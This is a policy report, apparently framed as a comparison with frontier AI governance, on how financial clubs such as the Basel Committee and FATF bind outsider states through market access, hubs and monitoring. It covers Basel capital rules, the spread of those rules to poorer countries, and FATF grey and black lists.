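# How financial clubs bind non-members, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

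## Financial clubs, outsiders and the three conditions

A financial club is a small body of states or regulators that writes financial standards and expects others to follow them. The best known are the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum levels for the capital that banks hold against losses, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Most states have no seat in either body, but many have still rewritten their banking or criminal law to match the standards. In this report, an outsider is a state that had no vote on the standard, or a firm based in such a state. The usual explanation for why outsiders comply rests on three conditions: international business runs through a few financial centres, outsiders depend on access to the markets there, and it is easy to check whether an outsider complies.

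A similar concentration now exists in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A few countries supply most of the advanced chips and cloud computing behind these models, although the models themselves are easy to copy. Whether a club could also bind outsiders in AI depends on what allowed financial clubs to do so.

### Standards without legal force

The Group of Ten industrial countries, together with Switzerland and Luxembourg, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. It has since grown to 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. The committee's *Charter* gives it no formal supranational authority and its decisions no legal force. Members decide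 by consensus, commit to writing the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date, and submit to reviews of whether they have done so. When choosing new members, the committee considers how much a country's banks matter to international financial stability, so countries whose banks matter least are the least likely to have a say in its rules. Non-members may comment on drafts and sit as observers in working groups. The committee nonetheless monitors whether its standards take effect "in member countries and beyond".

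FATF, founded in 1989, has similarly limited legal force but a wider reach. Its *Mandate* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, and the annex lists only 36 jurisdictions and two regional organisations as members. Yet FATF undertakes to promote its recommendations in all countries, through nine regional bodies modelled on it, and to coordinate action against the threat from "high-risk, non-co-operative jurisdictions". The regional bodies take part in drafting the standards, but the plenary that adopts them consists only of FATF members.

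Finance has no counterpart to the World Trade Organization, and Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, attributes this partly to the speed of markets. A treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify, and by then banks have invented new instruments and the detailed text is out of date. A few technically expert regulators can keep up better by working briefly on a narrow question and producing a non-binding text.

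An outsider's government is legally free to ignore a financial club's standard, but it bears costs if it does. Here, binding an outsider means changing its law or conduct through costs that the club imposes or causes, whether or not the outsider consented. Members impose costs through their own domestic law, for instance by setting conditions on foreign banks that want to do business in New York or London. They cause costs when private lenders and investors see a departure from the standard as a sign of weakness and charge more as a result.

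How much outsiders gain by adopting a financial club's rules depends on how much business its members control. Around 2000, by Simmons's figures, about 85 per cent of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar, and the US stock market made up nearly half of the world's stock market value. American or British central bankers had chaired the Basel Committee for nineteen of its first twenty-seven years. Simmons concludes that most of the convergence in financial rules during the 1980s and 1990s came from decisions the dominant financial centres had already made, with little mutual adjustment. Some outsiders who adopted the new rules would have preferred that nobody had introduced them.

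### Adoption on paper and in practice

A government formally adopts the standard by passing a law that matches it. FATF rates this as "technical compliance", and separately rates "effectiveness", which depends on whether supervisors inspect, prosecutors charge and banks turn customers away. The gap between the two is large. By 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put FATF's forty recommendations into laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), a summary of FATF's own stocktaking. Many of the same countries still had trouble investigating large cross-border cases or keeping criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies.

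The contrast is starker for company ownership. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that about 52 per cent of countries had the laws needed to establish who really owns or controls a company, but only 9 per cent met the effectiveness requirement. At most, then, about one in six of the countries with the laws made them work. These figures cover FATF members as well as outsiders, so they don't prove that outsiders in particular pass laws they don't intend to enforce, and a poor rating may reflect a shortage of trained investigators as easily as a decision not to enforce. Still, the gap makes the number of laws passed an unreliable measure of a club's power. Simmons wrote that the Basel capital ratio had spread well beyond the committee's members, but that the quality of implementation "remains to be seen".

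### When outsiders copy and when they diverge

Simmons's framework begins with a dominant financial centre, in practice the United States, often joined by Britain, that changes one of its own rules. She takes this change as given, with its causes in domestic politics, such as a banking crisis or a campaign against drug money. Foreign objections will not make the centre reverse the change, because its home market is so large that it loses less by trying to change everyone else's rules than by giving up its own. The outcome then depends on two things.

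The first variable is whether other countries gain by copying the new rule or by diverging from it, which Simmons judges by the effect on their firms' profits. If keeping the old rule makes a country a riskier or costlier place to do business, its firms gain from copying the new one. If customers leave the centre to find something the new rule forbids, a country that still offers it can charge a premium. The second variable is whether divergence harms the centre through a negative externality, meaning harm that one party's conduct imposes on another. The centre should be willing to spend up to the value of that harm on changing foreign rules, and has no reason to try if there is none. The two variables give four combinations, and Simmons offers a case for each.

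Bank capital illustrates the easy combination, in which divergence would hurt the centre but other countries benefit from copying its rules. A badly capitalised bank abroad can pass its losses on because banks lend heavily to one another. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks averaged about 58 per cent of total assets among banks in the countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements. Foreign supervisors had their own reason to follow the centre, since lenders cannot easily see how sound a foreign bank is and a recognised capital rule serves as a signal. The governor of Australia's central bank observed in 1995 that once the leading countries had adopted such a rule, banks from elsewhere risked looking inferior without it. In this case, Simmons expects an international body to do little more than publish the standard and train people to apply it.

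Money laundering is the hard case because divergence from the centre's rules harms the centre and is profitable for the places that diverge. Strict reporting in the United States makes bank secrecy elsewhere more valuable, and places that still offer secrecy can demand better terms as their number falls. In 1996, bankers in Liechtenstein described even a mild duty to report suspicious activity as a direct threat to the country's competitiveness. Rules will then converge only under political pressure. If the harm comes from a few stable and identifiable places, the centre can deal with them one at a time. If the business can move to another haven, the centre needs a broad organisation that monitors everyone and coordinates punishment, so that no member leaves the punishing to the others.

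The United States first tried to act alone. In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to negotiate for foreign banks to record cash deposits above $10,000. It also gave the president power to shut banks that refused out of the American clearing system, through which banks settle dollar payments. The effort achieved little. The Treasury opposed it, and the threat created a risk that foreigners might build alternatives to American clearing and that other governments might retaliate against American banks. FATF was created a year later, and it later examined its members' laws and named uncooperative outsiders.

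In accounting standards for companies that sell shares to the public, others benefit from copying the centre's rules, and the centre suffers little harm if they diverge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required any company listed on an American exchange to present its accounts under American rules, so foreign companies that wanted American capital had to pay to convert theirs. Converting could also be embarrassing. Daimler-Benz, the German carmaker, showed a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German rules but a loss of 1.8 billion marks under American ones. Because companies came to the regulator voluntarily, Simmons expects any international body to be weak. She found that the committee then drafting international accounting standards mainly made rules close to the American ones look multilateral.

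In the last combination, others have no wish to copy the centre and the centre does not mind. Convergence should then be rare, and international bodies should have little to do. Simmons's example, information sharing among securities regulators pursuing fraud, fits this prediction badly. As she expected, regulators dislike handing over confidential data about their own firms, but by the end of 1997 American regulators had signed more than ninety bilateral agreements to exchange it. She concedes that she had probably underestimated the harm to the United States, and adds that it was easy to deal with one country at a time. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after splitting its dangerous positions between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, and regulators came to see shared information as a protection for the whole system. In 1996, forty-nine exchanges and clearing houses and fourteen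 regulators signed multilateral agreements.

The comparison between bank capital and money laundering supports Simmons's theory, although one can object that a case which changes category when its outcome is surprising is a weak test. Simmons says that the size of an externality is difficult to specify in advance, and she chose her four cases to illustrate the combinations. But bank capital and money laundering had the same dominant centre, and divergence threatened it in both cases. They differed in what a holdout stood to earn, which explains why the bank capital standard spread with little coercion while the money laundering standard needed sustained pressure and still met resistance in 2001.

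### Hubs, surveillance and exclusion

Simmons treats the dominance of the centre as a constant. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examine where such dominance comes from and what a government can do with it. They describe the world economy as a set of networks of nodes (banks, exchanges, data centres) joined by ties that carry money, goods or information. They argue that these networks concentrate power, rather than spreading it as many scholars had expected, for reasons that have little to do with statecraft. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A payment or messaging service becomes more useful with each user who joins, and a central intermediary is cheaper to run than thousands of separate links. Firms at the centre also learn more, which draws others towards them. Once a hub exists, it makes sense for a bank to leave only if many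 others leave at the same time.

Stuster (2021) points out in *The New Network Literature* that the theory depends on betweenness centrality, rather than simply the number of connections. Betweenness centrality measures how much a node acts as a broker between others that aren't connected to each other. A busy port has many connections but little power if traffic can go through another port beside it. From here on, centrality means the degree to which traffic or supply must pass through a few places.

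A state that controls such a hub gains two powers, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers could observe everyone, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others the use of it. Britain had both before the First World War. Because world trade, finance and insurance ran through London, British planners could see where strategic goods were going, and they drew up plans to use the country's near monopoly of communications to disrupt enemy economies. Germany depended on British-controlled undersea cables and tried to escape that dependence by developing wireless.

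A government can use a hub only if it has physical or legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can give the orders and enforce them. Having the hub on its territory is not enough. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT, the service that carries payment messages between most of the world's large banks, with the internet. The United States and the European Union could use both effects through SWIFT when they agreed. On the internet, the United States collected vast amounts of intelligence from traffic passing through American companies, but it seldom tried to shut anyone out. It had committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control, lacked legal tools to make the companies exclude others, and thought that an open internet served its interests. The European Union had authority over important financial hubs, but its regulatory machinery was fragmented and it could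 rarely act without unanimity among its members.

Control of a hub differs from control of a large market. If a country closes its own market to an outsider, the outsider loses its business there but can try to sell elsewhere. Closing a hub also interrupts the outsider's business with third parties who have no quarrel with it. In finance the two powers have tended to occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but the distinction matters in any field where one exists without the other.

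Hubs have limits too. Oil has so many sellers and routes that no single point controls it, and a country that has cut itself off from world commerce has less to lose. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay with a hub only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that each use of it for coercion gives others a reason to build an alternative. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, expects hubs to last if replacing them would take massive fixed investment, and to be fragile if a new technology could make them unnecessary. He also expects a state that controls a hub to attempt coercion more often, because it needs fewer allies and loses less by trying, but not necessarily to succeed. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of secondary sanctions had moved European allies.

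It is unsettled whether using a hub heavily for coercion weakens it. Some contributors to Drezner's volume think it does. Stuster replies that a rising power would build its own networks even if nobody had coerced it, and that Russian, Chinese and European attempts to get round the dollar system had achieved little by 2021. The evidence he reviews cannot show whether states build networks because of coercion or would have built them anyway, since the states with the most reason to fear exclusion often also have the most reason to want their own networks.

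### The conditions as questions, and a compliance test

Centrality depends on how much of the relevant traffic or supply passes through the hub and how soon an outsider could bypass it. A hub that carries nearly everything today may give little leverage if a substitute is two years away, and a threat may prompt outsiders to start building one. Whether the hub can be used as leverage also depends on who governs it and whether their law allows it.

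Market access means permission to sell, borrow, clear payments or buy inputs in the members' markets. The relevant measure is the cost of exclusion, which is usually less than the total value of the business because an outsider can replace some of it.

Monitoring means finding out whether a party follows a rule. Monitoring arrangements differ in who does the checking, how much it costs and what errors it produces. Hubs can make checking cheap because records accumulate there in the ordinary course of business. Checking those records is a regulatory use of the panopticon effect. Someone other than the club may also bear the cost. An industry estimate from the early 1990s, cited by Simmons, put the cost to American banks of reporting large cash transactions to the Treasury at as much as $136 million a year. Monitoring can also miss breaches or lead to punishment of the innocent.

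A simple inequality shows how the three conditions work together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. Let C be the cost of complying and D the extra profit from being a holdout. Let p be the chance that the club finds and punishes a breach, s the share of the lost business that the outsider cannot replace, and L the value of access. An outsider that complies keeps L and pays C. One that refuses keeps L, earns D, and can expect to lose p × s × L. Compliance is therefore the better choice when

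C + D < p × s × L.

Suppose C = 10, D = 15, L = 100, p = 0.5 and s = 0.8. Complying costs the outsider 25 in expense and forgone profit, while refusing costs an expected 40, so it complies. If a bypass appears and only 30% of the lost business is irreplaceable, s falls to 0.3, the expected cost of refusing falls to 15, and the outsider refuses. It also refuses if s stays at 0.8 but p, the chance of discovery and punishment, drops to 0.2, which lowers the expected cost to 16. The market is worth 100 in all three cases. Because the terms multiply, a very large market cannot make up for a bypass that replaces nearly everything, or for checks that find almost nothing.

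Simmons's distinction between copying and diverging corresponds to the sign of D. Where copying brings in business, as with bank capital, D is negative, and if the gain exceeds C, the outsider complies without any threat. Where secrecy attracts business, D is positive and rises as other havens close. If D rises from 15 to 35 in the first example, the cost of complying reaches 45, which exceeds the expected penalty of 40. The last holdouts may therefore be the hardest to move, even when the same threat was enough for everyone before them.

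False accusations also weaken the threat. If the club wrongly punishes a compliant outsider with probability q, compliance no longer guarantees safety, so p in the inequality becomes p − q. With q = 0.2 in the first example, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, just below 25. The outsider then has no reason to comply, even though the club catches half of all breaches.

The test treats a country as a single party weighing costs and benefits, but a rule may hurt its banks while benefiting its treasury. It also assumes that the club will carry out its threats, which is doubtful where exclusion would hurt the members' own firms. Finally, it overlooks governments that adopt a standard because they think it is sound. Nobody has bound these governments, even if their law closely resembles the club's.

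It also offers only two choices, but FATF's ratings suggest a third, which is to pass a law and not enforce it. Suppose such a law costs 2 to pass, preserves the whole holdout profit of 15, and lowers the chance of punishment to 0.1 because examiners check little beyond the statutes. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 10, against 25 for real compliance and 40 for open refusal. With these numbers, the outsider promptly passes the law but doesn't change its conduct. To change that conduct, the club would have to check whether the law is enforced, which is slower and more expensive.

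## Bank capital rules: outsiders copy the standard to keep access

A bank's capital is the funding it does not owe to anyone, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can absorb more bad loans before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord set a minimum level of capital for international banks. By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had implemented it, as Quillin notes, even though the accord had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically to spread it.

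### From a two-country deal to the accord

The accord grew out of an American quarrel over the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest US commercial banks had lent 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not service the loans. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needed $8.4 billion from the United States for its rescue, and Congress demanded stricter capital rules for the banks in return. The banks replied that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, would then undercut them, so Congress tied the higher requirements to an international agreement. Simmons traces the rules instead to the collapse of many savings and loan institutions later in the decade, but in both accounts the pressure came from inside the United States.

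Talks in the Basel Committee moved slowly. In January 1986 American regulators published their own plan, and the banks repeated their complaint about foreign rivals. That autumn the regulators set the plan aside to work with the Bank of England, which was revising a similar system. The two sides published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. In the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), they said they hoped other countries would follow it.

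Japan, Germany and France had seats on the Basel Committee but took no part in this deal. According to some accounts that Simmons cites, they accepted the framework with minor changes because they feared that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. Japanese bankers thought the framework's real purpose was to slow their growth, but they needed access to both markets. Oatley and Nabors (1998) go further in *Redistributive Cooperation*, arguing that the United States used its market power to rule out keeping the status quo, and that the accord shifted income from Japanese to American banks.

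That account leaves out what Japan wanted and what it won. The Japanese finance ministry was itself worried about how little capital its banks held, and foreign pressure helped it impose stricter rules at home. It also had bargaining power, because Japanese banks made more than a third of the world's international loans and an agreement without them would have done little for their American competitors. These banks owned large blocks of shares worth far more than they had paid. The ministry insisted that the unrealised gains count as capital, while the American and British negotiators wanted to exclude them. The final agreement let banks count 45 per cent of the gains. The central banks of the Group of Ten countries published the framework in December 1987 and completed it the following year, and banks in those countries had until 1992 to reach the minimum.

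Outsiders had no comparable leverage. Hong Kong had no seat on the committee, but its regulator was already responding to the US–UK agreement before the other members had accepted it. The Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking (1987) promised to examine the territory's own standards in light of the agreement, and added that it would matter even more if Japan joined.

### The 8 per cent ratio

Under the accord, a bank needs capital equal to at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, it multiplies each asset by a percentage that stands for the risk of default, and adds up the results. Ordinary company loans counted in full in 1988, home mortgages at half their value, and claims on banks in the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, at a fifth. Bonds issued by OECD governments counted for nothing. A bank with assets of 200 might look like this:

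| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Mortgages | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| OECD government bonds | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 125 |

Its minimum capital is 8 per cent of 125, or 10. If it sold the government bonds and lent the money to companies, its total assets would stay at 200, but its risk-weighted assets would rise to 175 and its minimum capital to 14.

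A ratio of this kind is easy for others to check. The bank calculates it at its own expense from accounts it must prepare anyway, and its auditor and home supervisor have already examined those accounts. A lender in London can compare a bank in Bangkok with one in Toronto by reading one number from each annual report. The regulators behind the US–UK proposal deliberately kept the number of weights small because they thought finer distinctions, though possible, would add complexity and reporting work without any assurance of a better result. They also left differences in the quality of company loans to bank examiners, who inspect the loans directly.

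The ratio is easy to check because it is simple, but that simplicity also means it can understate a bank's risk. Oatley points out that the 1988 rules gave the same weight to a loan to a company with the highest credit rating and a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up pays more interest, so a bank could earn more by making riskier loans without changing its ratio.

It could also move assets off its balance sheet. Suppose the bank in the table has capital of exactly 10. It packages 25 of its soundest company loans into securities, sells them to investors, and buys government bonds with the money. Its risk-weighted assets fall to 100 and its ratio rises from 8 to 10 per cent, although its remaining company loans are worse on average. It can then lend another 25 to weak companies, which returns the ratio to 8 per cent but leaves the bank with riskier loans than it started with.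 The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated that securities used for such purposes equalled more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks, and in several cases close to half.

The capital figure can also mislead. If companies will never repay 4 of what they borrowed from the bank, and the bank has not recorded the loss, it still reports 8 per cent, but its real capital is 6 and its real ratio is about 5 per cent. Japan's concession added another weakness, because capital made up of gains on shares disappears when the stock market falls. This happened to Japanese banks in the 1990s, just as many of their loans were going bad. Outsiders can check that a bank has published a ratio of 8 per cent, but they need someone with access to the loan files to tell them whether the figure is reliable. Measures of AI capability have the same problem when rules depend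 on them.

### Reputation and entry

The ratio spread quickly after 1988. The European Union based its own directive on it, and by 1994 all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, had capital requirements. Reportedly, 92 per cent used a risk weighting like Basel's. Simmons warns that these figures may be exaggerated and treats them mainly as a sign that regulators wanted to emulate the leading countries. Her caution is justified because the figures come from a speech by the Basel Committee's chairman and describe rules, which may differ from what banks did. The survey is better evidence that regulators wanted to appear to follow Basel than that banks outside the Group of Ten had become safer.

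Two mechanisms could have produced this. One is a bank's reputation with its counterparties, the banks and investors it transacts with, who treat the ratio as a signal of soundness. They can penalise a bank that falls short without any official deciding to, and no government can waive that penalty.

The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 shows how much governments would pay to restore such a reputation. Indonesia planned to raise its banks' capital ratios to 4 per cent by the end of 1998, 8 per cent a year later and 10 per cent by the end of 2000, at an estimated cost of nearly 15 per cent of its annual output. Thailand chose 8.5 per cent for its surviving banks. Simmons concludes that market pressure did far more than organised political pressure to spread the standard. These two cases are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because both governments were also borrowing from the IMF and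 had to satisfy it as well as private lenders. Basel standards came up in every programme the IMF discussed with Asian borrowers.

The second mechanism is an entry condition that a host regulator sets for foreign banks that want to operate in its market. The clearest American example is the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which Congress passed in December 1991, five months after regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. The bank had divided its business between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so that no supervisor saw all of it, and had secretly gained control of banks in the United States.

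Under the Act, a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open an American branch. As a rule, the Federal Reserve can approve the branch only if the bank's home authorities exercise "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis", meaning that they oversee the entire group, including its foreign offices and subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve can also close an existing branch if supervision at home falls short. Since Congress relaxed the test in 1996, the Federal Reserve may also approve a bank whose home authorities are still actively working towards consolidated supervision.

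This condition requires more of the home country than the 8 per cent ratio does. A government cannot meet it by copying a number into law, because the Federal Reserve asks whether the home supervisor receives reports on the whole group, examines it and can act on what it finds. The applicant has to supply the evidence, which limits the host's work. The Federal Reserve may also consider the applicant's financial resources, and the Act ordered a study of how to convert foreign banks' capital into American terms, using the Basel framework as one standard for comparison.

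Entry conditions bind fewer countries than reputation does. In the compliance test, the value of access, L, is what a country's banks would earn from American branches, which is close to zero if those banks have no plans to go abroad. The Act also can't explain the standard's early spread, because Congress passed it three years after the accord. Fear of losing access to New York and London had, however, influenced Japan well before any such statute existed. Where banks do want to expand abroad, entry conditions and reputation reinforce each other. Jones and Zeitz note that adopting Basel standards can help a country's banks enter committee members' markets and can make it easier for foreign banks to operate there.

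### What regulators in poorer countries adopt

Low-income countries are a hard test for any explanation based on access, because their banks are mostly small and domestic and the later standards are far more complicated than the 1988 ratio. Basel II, published in 2004, replaced the coarse weights with credit ratings or banks' own risk models. Basel III, the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, required more and better-quality capital. Ward (2002) judged Basel II unsuitable for wide use because it relied on markets and supervisors that fail more often in developing countries. Ward still thought that policymakers there had little choice but to implement at least part of it.

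Studies of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America suggest that they had more choice than that. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, finds that regulators and large banks wanted to improve their standing with foreign investors and foreign regulators, that politicians hoped to attract capital, and that ideas from international policy circles also had influence. Iran, which is not one of the eleven, is another example. In January 2016, three days after international sanctions were lifted, the governor of its central bank announced that he would move quickly to implement the latest standards. Foreign companies were interested in Iran but distrusted its banks, and he needed to reassure the lenders that would process the companies' payments.

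Other pressures worked against adoption. Politicians who used banks to direct credit to favoured industries did not want to lose control of them, small domestic banks objected to the expense, and some regulators doubted that they could administer such complex rules or that the rules suited their countries. Jones finds that very few regulators adopted the standards in full. Some updated their rules as the committee did, some adopted only selected parts, and others kept the much simpler rules of the 1980s.

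Counts of adopters hide this variety. In 2015, 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions had implemented Basel II at least partially or were doing so, and 81 had taken steps towards at least one component of Basel III, according to MFW4A's *Basel Standards and Developing Countries*. A country could count as an adopter after adopting very little of the standard. In 2008, Colombia had six of Basel II's ten components in place and Madagascar had one. Jones and Zeitz conclude that the common belief that the Basel standards are widely adopted is "only partly true".

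A regulator can gain much of the reputation for applying Basel II by adopting only the easiest parts, because a foreign lender will notice whether a country claims to apply the standard but is unlikely to ask which components it has left out. Some selective adoption is also sound policy, since a supervisor with a small staff may do more good by enforcing a simple ratio than by approving risk models it cannot evaluate. The number of components in force therefore doesn't show whether a country is evading the standard or adapting it sensibly, and it is weak evidence of what happens inside the banks.

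### When the hub delays

The United States has itself been slow to apply the last part of Basel III. The committee agreed it in December 2017, to take effect from January 2022 with a five-year phase-in, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Support Conclusion of Reforms to International Capital Standards*. American regulators published a proposal only in 2023. It differed significantly from the international text, and it failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent for the banks affected, and a 2024 revision cut the increase to 9 per cent for the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

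The regulators started again in March 2026 with a package that would lower total capital in the banking system, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo cited in OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) shows that they also moved the main size threshold from $100 billion in assets to $700 billion. No bank in a low-income country comes near either figure. Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote that month. The rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026), which means mid-2027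 at the earliest, more than five years after the date in the 2017 agreement.

The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025. But it postponed the rules for banks' trading business, and in 2025 postponed them again, to January 2027, because its banks would otherwise have faced stricter requirements than their American competitors. Britain moved its own start date to January 2027, also citing uncertainty about American plans. According to GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*, the Basel Committee had earlier judged the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU had cut the capital required for loans to small firms by about a quarter. European banks still kept their access to world markets. A member with a large market can ignore part of the standard and keep its access, which a small outsider could not count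 on doing.

Delay at the hub should weaken an outsider's reasons to copy. Suppose that adopting the new rules costs its banks 4 and the better reputation is worth 7, so that C + D is −3 and it complies without any threat. If lenders care less about rules that New York does not yet apply, and the reputation is worth only 3, C + D becomes 1. The outsider would then comply only under threat, and American regulators can hardly penalise foreign banks for not following rules that they have not imposed on their own. Waiting also has value, since a country that had copied the American draft of 2023 would have stricter rules than the United States now plans to adopt. The European and British postponements fit this reasoning, but Europe and Britain are members with large markets, and outsiders may react differently. The delay does not undo earlier adoption, because the older ratios remain in force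 in the United States and a bank that fell below them would still look weak to its lenders.

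## Anti-money-laundering lists: how they work and whether they hurt

Bank capital rules spread partly because countries gained by copying them. Countries had an incentive not to copy rules against money laundering, and the first American attempt to impose such rules abroad failed. The Kerry Amendment of 1988, named after Senator John Kerry, let the president shut uncooperative foreign banks out of dollar clearing. Simmons attributes its failure to the Treasury's opposition and the risk of foreign reprisals, and the size of the penalty probably contributed. A bank without dollar clearing can no longer pay or collect from many of its foreign partners, so using the power in a dispute over cash records would also have interrupted payments owed to American firms. In the compliance test, the value of access, L, was very large, but the chance of punishment, p, was close to zero.

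The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies and the European Commission founded FATF with eight other countries the following year, to coordinate action against the proceeds of the drug trade. Acting together reduced two weaknesses of the American law, because members could share the cost of punishing a haven, and a haven that lost its business in New York could not simply move it to London. But as fewer places offered secrecy, the remaining havens could still charge more for it.

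FATF's original design did not include public lists. According to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), members could not even agree to publish a white list of countries with strong controls. Instead, they reviewed one another's laws and kept sterner measures for members that persistently failed to comply. Austria, for example, dropped one of its financial secrecy laws after FATF threatened to expel it (Nershi, 2021, *Testing Money Laundering's Economic Costs*). FATF could not expel non-members, so it needed another threat for them.

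### The first blacklist, 2000–2006

By the late 1990s many non-members had adopted FATF's standards voluntarily, often with technical help from the G7, but a small group with very large financial sectors resisted. In February 2000 FATF published criteria for naming "non-cooperative countries and territories", and a list of countermeasures ranging from warning banks to imposing full economic sanctions. By June it had reviewed 29 jurisdictions and, by Nershi's count, listed 15 of them. It added eight more the next year.

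Every jurisdiction had come off the list by 2006. FATF then suspended the process, largely because of strong criticism from the World Bank and the IMF. Nershi credits the list with near-universal adoption of FATF's standards, while Case-Ruchala and Nance describe a mixed record in which some targets complied fully, some partly and some not at all. Even a clear success can be hard to attribute to the list. Nauru, a Pacific island state, reluctantly complied after FATF listed it, but it was also under a unilateral American embargo, which most listed jurisdictions never face.

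In 2007 FATF set up the International Co-operation Review Group, which began to base listings on the evaluations countries already underwent. The present system, which dates from 2010, separates governments that promise to fix their shortcomings from those that FATF considers a more serious risk.

### From evaluation to countermeasures

A listing now begins with a mutual evaluation, which each country undergoes about once a decade. A team of experts compares the country's laws with FATF's recommendations, then visits to see how the system works in practice. The team drafts a report, the government can respond, and the FATF plenary discusses the report before publishing it. The latest round began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). It gives more weight than earlier rounds to whether a country's laws have any effect. FATF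 members are evaluated too, and in June 2026 the plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF 2026).

The review group examines the countries with the most serious deficiencies, and the plenary decides whether to list them. A country goes on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", if its government makes a high-level commitment to an action plan with deadlines. The government then reports on its progress. Once it has carried out the plan, assessors visit to confirm the changes, and the plenary can remove the country from the list.

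FATF can put a country on its black list, officially "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", if the government fails to act or refuses to cooperate. It may ask other countries to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions from the listed country. It may also ask for countermeasures, in which governments require their banks to restrict or end business there. FATF cannot give orders to banks, so each government must turn its requests into domestic rules or guidance.

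FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18 (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Vietnam stayed on the list with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

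| Status | What FATF asks of other countries | Who is there after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | No enhanced due diligence | 18 jurisdictions, including Venezuela, Vietnam and the British Virgin Islands |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Enhanced due diligence | Myanmar |
| Black list, with countermeasures | Restrict or end financial business | Iran and North Korea |

Since 2007 FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Both countries are also under separate sanctions, so it is hard to tell from their isolation what FATF's own penalty does. The dispute over whether lists hurt is therefore mainly about the milder categories.

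Grey-listing has only slight formal consequences for a country. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas says in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) that FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, but the commission still encouraged the firms it licenses to consider the grey list when they assess risk. The Bahamas has no seat at FATF and has itself been on FATF's lists, yet its regulator passed on a warning about other countries. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime office told banks in October to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies. Whether grey-listing hurts a country depends on how banks respond to these warnings.

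### How a warning could become a penalty

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks themselves penalize listed countries, which she calls market enforcement. FATF has a reputation as a credible judge of financial regulation, so banks treat a listing as a sign that business with a country has become riskier. Countries compete for foreign capital, and banks can take their money elsewhere, so governments change their laws to get it back or to avoid losing it.

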